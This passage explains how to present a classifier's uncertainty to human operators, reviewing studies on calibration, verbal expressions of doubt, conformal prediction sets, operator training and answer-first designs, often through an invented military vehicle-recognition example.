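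*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tried to cancel this distortion in advance by running each calibrated probability through an approximate inverse of the formula, so that 79% appears as roughly 90%. In one experiment, 150 online participants saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans, first alone and then with a model's estimate that the borrower would repay. Each participant saw one of five versions of the numbers: uncalibrated, calibrated, each of these with the correction, or a control version with random outcomes.

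Calibration alone barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions, perhaps because there was little miscalibration to fix. It lowered the rain model's expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8, and a change of a few points is hard to express on a five-point scale. In both experiments, adding the correction to the calibrated numbers made decisions correlate more strongly with predictions than calibration alone did. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, except for the random one.

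A higher correlation means that people's ratings tracked the predictions more closely. It does not show that they cancelled the right number of outings or approved the right loans. The correction also makes the displayed number wrong as a frequency, since labels marked 90% would be right only 79% of the time. An operator who copies the figure into a report, or follows a rule such as "confirm anything below 90%", would rely on a number the developer had deliberately inflated. For an operational display, it seems better to keep the calibrated figure and teach operators what it means, for instance by having them bet on labels and see the results.

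### What wrong scores do to people

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested how people respond when the stated confidence is misleading. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. A pilot group had solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so participants had little chance of checking the advice.

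When right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the final one. When the confidence levels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People were then more prone to give up a correct answer for confident wrong advice (the researchers' index of this error was 0.46, compared with 0.14 when confidence matched the advice) and to keep a wrong answer despite right advice given with low confidence (an index of 6.29, compared with 0.54).

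The study calls the first kind of advice "calibrated", but by a standard no real classifier could meet. When a calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.8, its label is wrong one time in five, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those wrong labels as miscalibrated. Their result is better read as a comparison between scores that are always high for right answers and low for wrong ones, and scores that do the reverse. Ordinary overconfidence, such as labels given 80% confidence that are right 70% of the time, should do less damage. Everyone also saw the puzzles in the same order and with the same confidence scores, so some of the difference may reflect how hard each puzzle was.

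If a classifier labels a bus as a personnel carrier with a score of 0.95, the operator sees a wrong label with high confidence, the combination that drew people away from correct answers in the study. Temperature scaling can reduce this harm only on average. Correct labels with low scores also do harm, because an operator may discard them for a worse guess.

Exaggerating a model's confidence can sometimes make people's final decisions more accurate, as Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). This result is compatible with the puzzle experiment if people underuse advice that is mostly right, because exaggerated confidence then pushes them towards good answers more often than bad ones. Half of the advice in the puzzle experiment was wrong, so pushing people towards it had no such advantage. A developer cannot count on this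 benefit with a forced-choice classifier, because every label it can give an unfamiliar object is wrong.

### Doubt expressed in words

Fregosi and colleagues used words for confidence because people find them easier to interpret than percentages, and because researchers disagree about where "high" begins. They cite one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium. Operators are likely to disagree too. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues examined how people in 24 countries read the likelihood terms in climate reports. Readers' estimates were less extreme than the official definitions, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their estimates closer to the definition. For a classifier, "fairly sure (70–90%)"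 keeps the quick impression of a word and leaves less room for interpretation.

Language models complicate this because they generate the words that express confidence themselves. A vision-language model asked to identify a vehicle may answer "This is a truck" or "This appears to be a truck, though the image is unclear". Answers phrased the second way are not necessarily less reliable, and the operator has no table defining what the phrases mean.

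Kim and colleagues studied how people respond to expressions of doubt in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with the help of answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People may read the impersonal version as a remark about medical knowledge instead of a warning about the answer in front of them. A classifier's display could similarly show "image unclear" or "this label may be wrong", and the second is probably harder to overlook.

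*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old, with how likely people thought the models' answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when they brought no gain in accuracy. When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt in line with the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

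A developer can apply this without relying on the model's own wording. The system can compute a score, check it against labelled images, and attach a fixed phrase to each tested range. Keeping answers to one length removes another misleading cue. Newer models may express uncertainty better than those from 2024. But in the 2026 *ConfidenceBench* test, some models' stated confidence was still worse than a constant guess, so their phrases need the same testing as percentages.

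### When a score improves decisions

Showing a model's confidence can make people's reliance on it more sensible without making their decisions more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to judge from census details, such as occupation and education, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers who saw the model's confidence in each prediction followed predictions more when the confidence was above 80% and doubted them more when it was below 60%, but their accuracy with the model's help did not improve.

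As with withheld labels, doubting the classifier improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the classifier on the doubtful cases. The workers in the income study had much the same information as the model, so they had little to add when it was unsure. The same was true of the participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues. Only 7 of the 148 who saw the uncertainty outperformed the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw the prediction alone. The icing pilots had information that the system lacked, as does a soldier with a second camera or a radio report.

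Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found a more favourable result with a similar task. Their 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000, most of them with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and another saw how often the model had been right about similar people, which is a frequency with a stated reference group. Participants did better with any kind of performance information than with none. Both confidence and accuracy for similar people helped them see when to trust the model, though accuracy for similar people appeared to help slightly more.

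Accuracy for similar cases also shows an operator where the classifier is weak, which a score does not. An operator who reads "Right for 6 of 10 vehicles seen at night" might switch to another camera. However, the cases have to be grouped well. Behzad and colleagues grouped theirs with a second model that was only 66% accurate at distinguishing the first model's right predictions from its wrong ones. For half of the wrong predictions, they deliberately picked cases with misleadingly high figures, so neither form of display could warn anyone about those errors.

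The clearest evidence that the effect depends on the classifier comes from *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023). In this study, 135 people sorted 192 noisy pictures into 16 categories, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers: one worse than the average person, one about equal and one better. Some saw only the classifier's top label, in a fixed shade of green, while others saw all 16 labels, with higher-scoring labels in darker green.

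Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. If accuracy without the scores were 70%, it would rise to about 73% with the best classifier and fall to about 64% with the worst. Showing confidence also made people less likely to change their first answer with the best classifier and more likely to do so with the other two, so they relied more on the worst one.

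The researchers suspect the quality of the scores, since the worst classifier also had the highest calibration error, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of low accuracy. Unlike the other display, the shaded one also showed the runners-up, which gave people more labels to switch to. With only 20 to 24 people in each group, differences between individuals may also have contributed. The result is a good reason to test a display with the actual classifier. It only weakly supports a rule that inaccurate classifiers should never show confidence, because one whose scores reliably picked out its few correct labels could still be useful.

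Feedback may account for some of the successes. Marusich, Behzad and Tejeda Lemus, with their colleagues, all told participants after each case whether they had been right, so people could learn how far to trust an answer shown with a given needle position or shade of green. An operator watching a video feed may never find out whether they were right. These positive results are therefore more likely to carry over to operators who have practised on cases with known answers than to those who first see the scores on duty.

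The findings also look more contradictory than they are because the studies measured different outcomes. Ingram and colleagues and Nizri and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the system, and displays that changed behaviour slightly barely changed those ratings. The Air Force researchers found differences in trust when people compared several models, and they note that someone who has used only one has nothing to compare it with. Speed can also improve while corrections get worse, as happened in the squirrel study.

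Ratings of usefulness are a poor way to choose a display. Participants in the puzzle experiment rated advice with high confidence at 2.48 on a four-point scale and advice with low confidence at 1.87. Whether the confidence matched the advice or contradicted it made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who chooses the display that users rate most useful may therefore choose the most overconfident one.

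## Showing several possible answers

A score of 39% beside "personnel carrier" is a reason for caution, but the operator can't tell from it which label came second. The simplest remedy is to list the classifier's three highest-scoring labels in order. For that vehicle, the list would be "personnel carrier, truck, tank".

Showing several possible answers puts the right one on the screen more often. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used a model that sorts online comments by emotion. Its first choice was right for 67% of the comments, and its first three choices included the right emotion for 94%. The operator still has to pick the right one, and in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* a second answer did little to help people on the items that the model got wrong.

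A list of fixed length also doesn't show how sure the classifier was. Three labels appear whether the first scored 99% or 39%, and when there are only four labels, a list of three rules out just one. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed 15 people with training in machine learning who had used three displays of a picture classifier: the top label, the top three, and the top three with probability bars. All 15 found the bars most helpful. Ten found the single label least helpful, and five the plain list of three. These are opinions, which were a poor guide to performance in the experiments on single labels. But the complaint about the plain list is easy to understand, since it gives people more to read without showing them when the extra labels are worth reading.

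### Lists that grow with doubt

Conformal prediction makes the list longer when the classifier is less sure. Its output is a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one at a stated rate, and that rate is the coverage. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and some labelled images held out from training. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, set out the procedure, which has four steps:

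1. Choose a target coverage, such as 90%. The remaining 10% is the permitted miss rate, α.
2. Run the classifier on each held-out image and calculate 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. A truck that got 95% for "truck" scores 0.05, and one that got 20% scores 0.80. (The literature calls this a nonconformity score; "misfit" is shorter.)
3. Sort the n misfits from smallest to largest and take number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
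4. For a new image, calculate the misfit of every label, and list each label whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a developer has 99 held-out images and wants 90% coverage. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit. If that is 0.70, the list includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. In the vehicle example, "personnel carrier" (39%) and "truck" (32%) pass, but "tank" (16%) and "car" (13%) do not, so the screen shows "personnel carrier or truck". If an image got 97% for "personnel carrier", the screen would show only that label.

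To see why the threshold works, suppose we know the true label of a new image from the same source as the 99, and we sort its misfit together with theirs. Because the images share a source, the new misfit is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, it is no higher than the threshold and the true label is on the list. Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate or its scores calibrated, but a poor classifier produces longer lists.

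In their experiment, Cresswell and colleagues used a more elaborate misfit, which adds up the probabilities from the top label down to the one in question. The running totals for the vehicle are 39%, 71%, 87% and 100%. A penalty for low-ranked labels keeps the lists short. The developer finds the threshold in the same way and gets the same guarantee.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee holds only on average. Over many new images like the held-out ones, at least 90% of the lists will contain the true label.

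Coverage is the share of all lists that contain the true label, not the chance that the list now on the screen does. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get a single label, which is correct for 582 of them, and the other 400 get longer lists, 318 of which contain the true label. Coverage is 90% overall, but it is 97% for the single labels and about 80% for the longer lists, where the operator most needs help. Hullman and colleagues note that some published work has wrongly described these lists as giving "personalized" uncertainty. The wording on the screen in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues encouraged the same mistake, because "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" appeared above each list of emotions.

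A developer can measure coverage separately for each length of list and display that figure instead. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues measured coverage this way in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), using a classifier with 1,000 labels and a target of 95%. Coverage was between 95% and 98% in every band of lengths they reported, but it may vary more with other classifiers.

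The average is also taken over the different sets of images the developer might have held out. With 99 held-out images, the finished system's true coverage will typically be about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so using 100 times as many would cut it to about 0.3 points.

The guarantee can fail in new conditions, such as when the held-out images were taken by day and the classifier is used at night. It also doesn't apply to objects that fit none of the labels. The combine harvester with raw scores of 6, 2, 1 and 0 gets 97% for "personnel carrier", so its list has one entry and looks just like a confident, correct identification. If 50 of every 1,000 objects on a road fit none of the labels, coverage across all 1,000 drops from 90% to 85.5%. Prediction sets therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar objects, just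 as single labels do.

### Rare labels

Average coverage can be high even when the lists often miss one label. Suppose 950 of 1,000 vehicles are trucks and 50 are personnel carriers, and the lists include the true label for 874 of the trucks and 26 of the carriers. Coverage is again 90%, but the lists include the true label for only about half of the carriers.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied this problem with photographs of plants and animals, where common species may have thousands of images and rare ones only a handful. One solution is to set a separate threshold for each label, using only the held-out images of that label. At a 90% target, this takes at least nine images per label. With eight, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth misfit to use as the threshold, so the label has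 to go on every list. A classifier with hundreds of species this rare would show hundreds of names for every photograph.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides each label's probability by how common the label is in the training data. If an image gets 60% for "truck" and 10% for "personnel carrier", and the training images are 80% trucks and 2% carriers, the adjusted values are 0.75 and 5, so the carrier goes on the list before the truck. If the probabilities are accurate, no other method with the same average list length has higher coverage, averaged equally over labels. The developer can also give extra weight to labels that are dangerous to leave out.

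The other compromise gives each label a threshold between the one calculated for that label alone and the one shared by all labels. It guarantees only 80% coverage when the target is 90%, but coverage stayed close to the target on the plant and animal data.

### Very long and empty lists

Zhang and colleagues' system gave one label or none to more than half of 25,000 ordinary photographs. But the median list had 15 labels for photographs that were hard to classify, and 63 after the researchers blurred the pictures as if through glass. Too few held-out images can also make lists long. With 99 of them and a target of 99.5%, the formula requires the 100th smallest misfit, which doesn't exist, so every list contains every label.

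The simple misfit can also produce empty lists. With a threshold of 0.70, an image whose labels score 28%, 26%, 24% and 22% gets an empty list because none reaches 30%. This can happen even with an accurate classifier. If its first choice is right 97% of the time and the target is 90%, the method tends to leave some lists empty, which lowers coverage toward the target.

If an empty prediction set leaves the screen blank, an operator could think that nothing is there or that the object is of an unknown type, when the classifier only gave similar scores to several labels it knows. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that an empty set cannot contain the true label, so the system can let the person choose from all the labels instead. For a video feed, a message such as "no label stands out" would be clearer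 than a blank screen.

### Experiments with people

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 450 people, randomly assigning each to one of three tasks and one of three conditions. The tasks were to recognise household objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, to judge the emotion in Reddit comments, and to say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants worked without help, with the model's top three labels, or with a prediction set. The researchers calibrated the sets so that they included the correct label about as often as the top-three lists did, roughly 92% to 98% of the time depending on the task, but the sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

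In all three tasks, people with prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people with top-three lists. For the comments, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%. Prediction sets also improved accuracy over no help in every task, while top-three lists did so significantly in only two. The advantage was largest when the set contained a single label. When the researchers gave another group longer sets for the comments, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had only one label.

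The sets were shorter than the top-three lists and also varied with the model's uncertainty, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. It also didn't test a single label with a score, the display many developers would otherwise choose. The model's first choice was right for 67.2% of the comments, so people with sets did worse than the model alone. They also did worse than the model on the names. Prediction sets saved significant time only in the names task.

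The results with photographs gave some evidence of anchoring, where people lean towards a suggestion even when it is wrong. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people with prediction sets tended to do worse on these objects than people with no help. Participants learned the right answer after each photograph, so they had a better chance than most operators of noticing these weaknesses.

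Those participants could choose a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the effect of removing that option in a study where 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about pictures. In a strict version, people could choose only from the set. A lenient version encouraged them to do so but allowed any label. People were more accurate with the strict version, which suggests that people using the lenient version often misjudged when to leave the set.

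In the strict version, the operator is certain to be wrong whenever the set lacks the true label. Raising the coverage makes this rarer, but it also makes the sets larger and the choice harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's system therefore tries different coverage levels and searches for the one at which people make the most correct choices.

A later paper, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), deals with people who would have been right on their own but are wrong because of the restriction. If the sets omit the true label for 10% of images, and an operator would have recognised 40% of those unaided, the restriction causes a mistake on 4% of all images. The paper gives a method for keeping this rate below a chosen limit, but the method relies on an assumption about people's choices that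 data can't verify. Its experiments, which used predictions from two studies with people, showed a trade-off between reducing this harm and raising accuracy.

The strict version is a bad idea if the classifier may be shown a school bus, because the operator, like the classifier, would have to label the bus as one of the listed vehicles.

### Sets for distorted pictures

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction sets with a much longer list of labels and with pictures unlike the training data. Their 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from a searchable list of 1,000 labels. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 with blur, snow or frost. One group had no help, and the others saw the classifier's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. Overall, people were right about 41% of the time without help and 63% to 66%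 with any of the three displays.

The differences between displays appear when the photographs are divided by difficulty. "Hard" means that the classifier gave the true label a low probability:

| Photographs | Average labels in set | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
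| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On easy distorted photographs, where the classifier's first choice was always right, the extra labels only hindered people. On hard ones, people did best with the prediction set. On photographs whose sets had about 30 labels, people without help were right 24% of the time. The set nearly doubled their accuracy, while the single wrong label lowered it. On photographs whose sets had about 91 labels, people without help were right 52% of the time. The set did not improve their accuracy, and the top-ten list, which included the true label for only one photograph in five, lowered it a great deal.

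An operator can't know in advance whether a picture is hard in this sense, because that depends on the true label, but they can always see how long the set is. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may be better to withhold predictions when a hard, unfamiliar picture would need a very long set.

The guarantee did not apply to distorted pictures, so it was lucky that the sets still contained the true label for 90% of the hard ones in the experiment. The researchers found about 80% with other selections of pictures. The sets kept their coverage by growing, and not every kind of change will make them grow. All of the distorted pictures also showed objects that had a label, so the experiment did not test cases like the harvester, which has no label and gets a short list of wrong names.

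More recently, Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, simulated a panel whose members each choose from the same prediction set. Their program selected which members to consult about each picture, which gave more accurate results than consulting a random group. They used labels that real people had given to two collections of pictures, but relied on a formula to model how narrowing the choice would affect people's answers. The simulation therefore can't show whether sharing a prediction set would lead the members of a real panel to make the same mistake.

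### Whether coverage is what a decision-maker needs

Hullman and colleagues question how well a set of possible labels supports decisions. A calibrated probability can be used directly in a cost rule like the one for withholding labels. The set "personnel carrier or truck" doesn't show which is more likely, so someone who wants the lowest average cost has no single best way to act on it. People come up with their own methods instead. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some participants picked a label first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others used the list to decide which labels to consider.

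Hullman and colleagues also describe interviews in which clinicians saw prediction sets as a way to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky. This is hazardous because coverage is an average over all cases. Sets with 95% coverage overall can still regularly omit a rare condition, even when the patient has it.

Hullman and colleagues also object that prediction sets don't reflect information that experts have and the model lacks. If a soldier hears by radio that a supply convoy is due, "truck" becomes more likely, but the set stays the same. Calibrated probabilities have the same fault. Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that developers should avoid sets, since people often misuse probabilities too. They propose that researchers start with what the decision-maker needs, such as short lists or a limit on losses, and then get as much coverage as those requirements allow.

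One reply is to specify the action along with the set. Kiyani and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a cautious decision-maker should look at the worst outcome of each action among the listed labels, and take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this rule ignores labels outside the set, where a rare mistake might be catastrophic. They add a penalty for those labels:

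worst expected cost = worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside)

The penalty applies only when an action's worst loss outside the set is higher than its worst loss inside it. Suppose the set is "personnel carrier or tank", coverage is 90%, and every truck and car in the area is civilian. Firing has a loss of 0 if the object is a carrier or a tank and 1,000 if it is a truck or a car. Looking again always has a loss of 20. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues uses only the worst loss inside the set, which is 0 for firing and 20 for looking again, so the soldier fires. Under the other rule, the value for firing is 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and the value for looking again is still 20, so the soldier looks again.

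Wang and Dobriban also choose which answers go in each set to keep this loss low, and report fewer critical mistakes than with other methods in tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical tasks. They derive the rule for sets whose coverage holds in every individual case, but in practice apply it to sets whose coverage holds only on average. The soldier's 10% could therefore be far too low for the vehicle in view. The calculation also leaves out unlisted vehicles, such as a bus, unless the developer adds "something else" to the possible outcomes. Held-out images of listed vehicles can't be used to estimate how often that outcome occurs.

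Another option is to build the set from both the expert's knowledge and the model's. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the expert first proposes a set of plausible labels, and the model then removes unlikely ones and adds others. The developer sets a maximum rate at which the model may remove true labels the expert included, and a minimum rate at which it must add true labels the expert missed. If the expert's sets contain the true label 90% of the time, and the maximum is 5% and the minimum 70%, the final sets will contain it at least 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 92.5% of the time.

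Noorani and colleagues found that the joint sets could have higher coverage than either party's own, be shorter, or both. They measured the sets, not the decisions people then made with them. They warn that people may change what they propose as they get used to the model, which would undermine rates calculated from their earlier proposals. To address this, they offer a version that adjusts as the true labels come in.

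### Choosing between a set and a score

A set is most useful when there are many labels and the operator can tell a few candidates apart by looking. Ding and colleagues give the example of an amateur who can't name a plant but can compare it with pictures of the species on a short list. A score would be of little use to that person because they have no other species in mind. With only four labels, a set saves little reading, so it seems better to show all four with calibrated scores.

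A score is also more useful than a set when the decision depends on a single question, such as whether to pass a case on for review, because the operator can compare the score with a threshold. A set can help the operator see whether the remaining doubt matters. An operator deciding whether to raise an alarm may not need to know which vehicle it is if every vehicle on the list is civilian. If the list contains both a truck and a personnel carrier, the operator has a clear reason to get another view before doing anything irreversible. In both cases, the operator has to remember that the true label may not be on the list.

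That is easier to remember if the screen offers "none of these" beside the labels. The three trials with people used only objects that had a label, so they don't show how often operators would choose this option when shown a bus, or whether a short list of military vehicles would make them slower to recognise the bus.

A list is useful only if the operator has time to check it. An operator with ten seconds can compare two or three candidates but not thirty, and may settle for the first plausible one. The developer could set a maximum length based on how many labels operators can check in the time they have, and withhold any list that exceeds it. Shortening the list to fit would be worse, because it would no longer have the stated coverage and operators couldn't tell by looking at it.

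## Preparing operators and ordering the decision

A "none of these" button is of little use to an operator who believes that the classifier automatically rejects objects it has no label for, such as a bus. Scores and lists don't correct that belief, so the operator needs to know beforehand that the classifier always gives a label, which labels it has, and where it tends to fail.

### What to put in a briefing

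Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave people a short card about a program that detects traffic lights in blurred road pictures. The card listed the program's inputs, outputs and training data, and its accuracy for different kinds of picture. The program was right on 78% of pictures overall, but only 62% of those with one to four traffic lights. The card also gave the accuracy of people working alone, 72%, which helps an operator judge when to overrule the program.

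A card for a forced-choice classifier also needs the full list of labels and a statement of what happens to everything else. For the invented vehicle classifier, it could read:

> This program labels every object a personnel carrier, a truck, a tank or a car. It has no "unknown" label, so it will give a bus or a harvester one of these four labels, sometimes with a score above 90%. In tests on vehicles of these four types, it was right 92% of the time by day and 74% at night, when trained analysts were right 85% of the time. If the object is none of the four, press "none of these".

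Reading about a model's limits may change little by itself. In a preregistered study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 photographs of skin lesions each. Each photograph came with a classifier's melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the classifier, and a map of the pixels that influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw two confident ones, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The researchers used five sets of photographs, which differed in how often and in what way the classifier was wrong.

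People who had learned about the limits trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples (73 out of 100 compared with 67). The examples may explain the difference, because the group that saw one of each kind without hearing about the limits did not differ significantly from either of these groups. Confident and unconfident examples had similar effects. People's ratings did not move closer to the classifier's actual performance over the 15 cases.

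The set of photographs explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from measures of the classifier's performance, while the briefing explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people meet matter more than what they hear in advance. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates everything at 70 will look well calibrated on a set where the classifier is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a harder one. Participants also never learned which predictions were wrong, and they rated their trust instead of making decisions. A warning helped in Chiang and Yin's earlier experiment, which measured reliance.

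### Practice on known failures

Mozannar and colleagues added lessons to their card. To find topics, they recorded when 25 people followed or ignored the traffic-light detector. A program then searched for groups of similar pictures in which a simple rule, either "use the detector" or "ignore it", would have prevented mistakes. A language model described each group and revised its description after seeing pictures that did not fit. Each lesson had three steps:

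1. The person judged one picture from the group, with the detector's answer on the screen.
2. The person learned whether they and the detector had been right.
3. The person read a description of the whole group, saw more pictures from it, and learned how accurate people and the detector were on them.

At the end, people repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Those who took the lessons then judged new pictures with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for people who had the detector and only the card. They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per picture instead of 7.8. People who practised with feedback on groups found by another method, but got no description of those groups, reached 80.4%, which was not a significant improvement. Adding live advice on when to use the detector brought no further gain.

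The lessons did not help in a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. There was probably less to teach, because the model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone and its explanations often included expressions of doubt. An earlier trial, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), found that only about half of the people who took its lessons could say where the model failed. Operators may therefore finish the training without learning where the classifier fails, so the operator test has to check whether they know.

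Practice errors should probably come in recognisable groups. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 289 people to assess a classifier of film reviews from four examples, each with its most influential words highlighted. Some participants saw the classifier treat "recommend" as a negative word in all four examples. They were less willing to recommend the classifier than participants who saw unrelated faults, and more of them cited the highlighted words as their reason. Operators should likewise learn more from several buses, all labelled as military, than from one bus among forty trucks.

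A practice set of 40 images for the vehicle classifier could look like this:

| Images | Classifier's answers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clear views of listed vehicles | All right, high scores | To show where the classifier can save time |
| 8 dark or dusty views of listed vehicles | 4 right and 4 wrong, low scores | To show that a low score is a reason to look again |
| 6 views of listed vehicles | All wrong, high scores | To show that a high score can be wrong |
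| 10 buses, harvesters and other unlisted objects | All wrong, 6 of them with high scores | To practise using "none of these" |

The errors in the practice set should be ones that this classifier made in testing, and operators should see the correct answer after each image. Half of the labels in this set are wrong, so the instructor must also tell operators what error rate to expect on duty. Otherwise, seeing so many confident errors could leave them too wary, as happened in the betting game. A final run of images with a realistic error rate would let them adjust.

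Practice can correct a false belief about the classifier, but it may not keep operators checking the labels after weeks of correct ones. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training does not prevent automation bias, so the order in which operators work matters too.

### Who answers first

The classifier's label can appear immediately, only after the operator has answered, or only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three, along with a design that made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. All but the first are cognitive forcing functions, designs that interrupt the quick acceptance of advice.

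The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Participants picked the right ingredient this often:

| | All meals | Meals with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

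When the advice was wrong, people followed it in 48% of cases under the forcing designs and in 64% when it appeared immediately. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the difference was smaller (26% versus 30%) and not statistically significant. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

Forcing also did not significantly improve performance across all the meals. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that people did about 5 points worse with forcing when the advice was right and 19 points better when it was wrong. At those rates, forcing improves performance overall only if more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. This is a rough calculation from one task, but it suggests asking operators to answer first for the kinds of image on which the classifier often fails, and not for easy ones, such as a clear view of a truck.

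Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies AI-assisted writing, warns that interrupting people too much can increase their mental load and reduce their performance.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the model's results from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. The model flagged every finding that it scored at 0.6 or higher. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The group that saw the flags from the start reported 20% of findings scored just below 0.6 and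 48% of those just above it, while the other group reported 25% and 40%. The scores just above and below the threshold were nearly the same, so the flag itself probably accounts for much of the increase.

Diagnosing first helped slightly when the model was wrong and hurt slightly when it was right. On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, participants who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the model's advice was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the advice was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. The two groups had almost the same overall accuracy, and both averaged about 190 seconds per image. The trial was too small to detect modest differences.

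After committing to their own diagnoses, the radiologists changed only about 5% of those that differed from the model's, although the model was more accurate than they were on most measures. Asking people to answer first therefore gives two fairly independent opinions, but they may then ignore good advice. Since people rarely change their minds just because the model's answer differs from theirs, a disagreement should lead to new evidence or a second reader.

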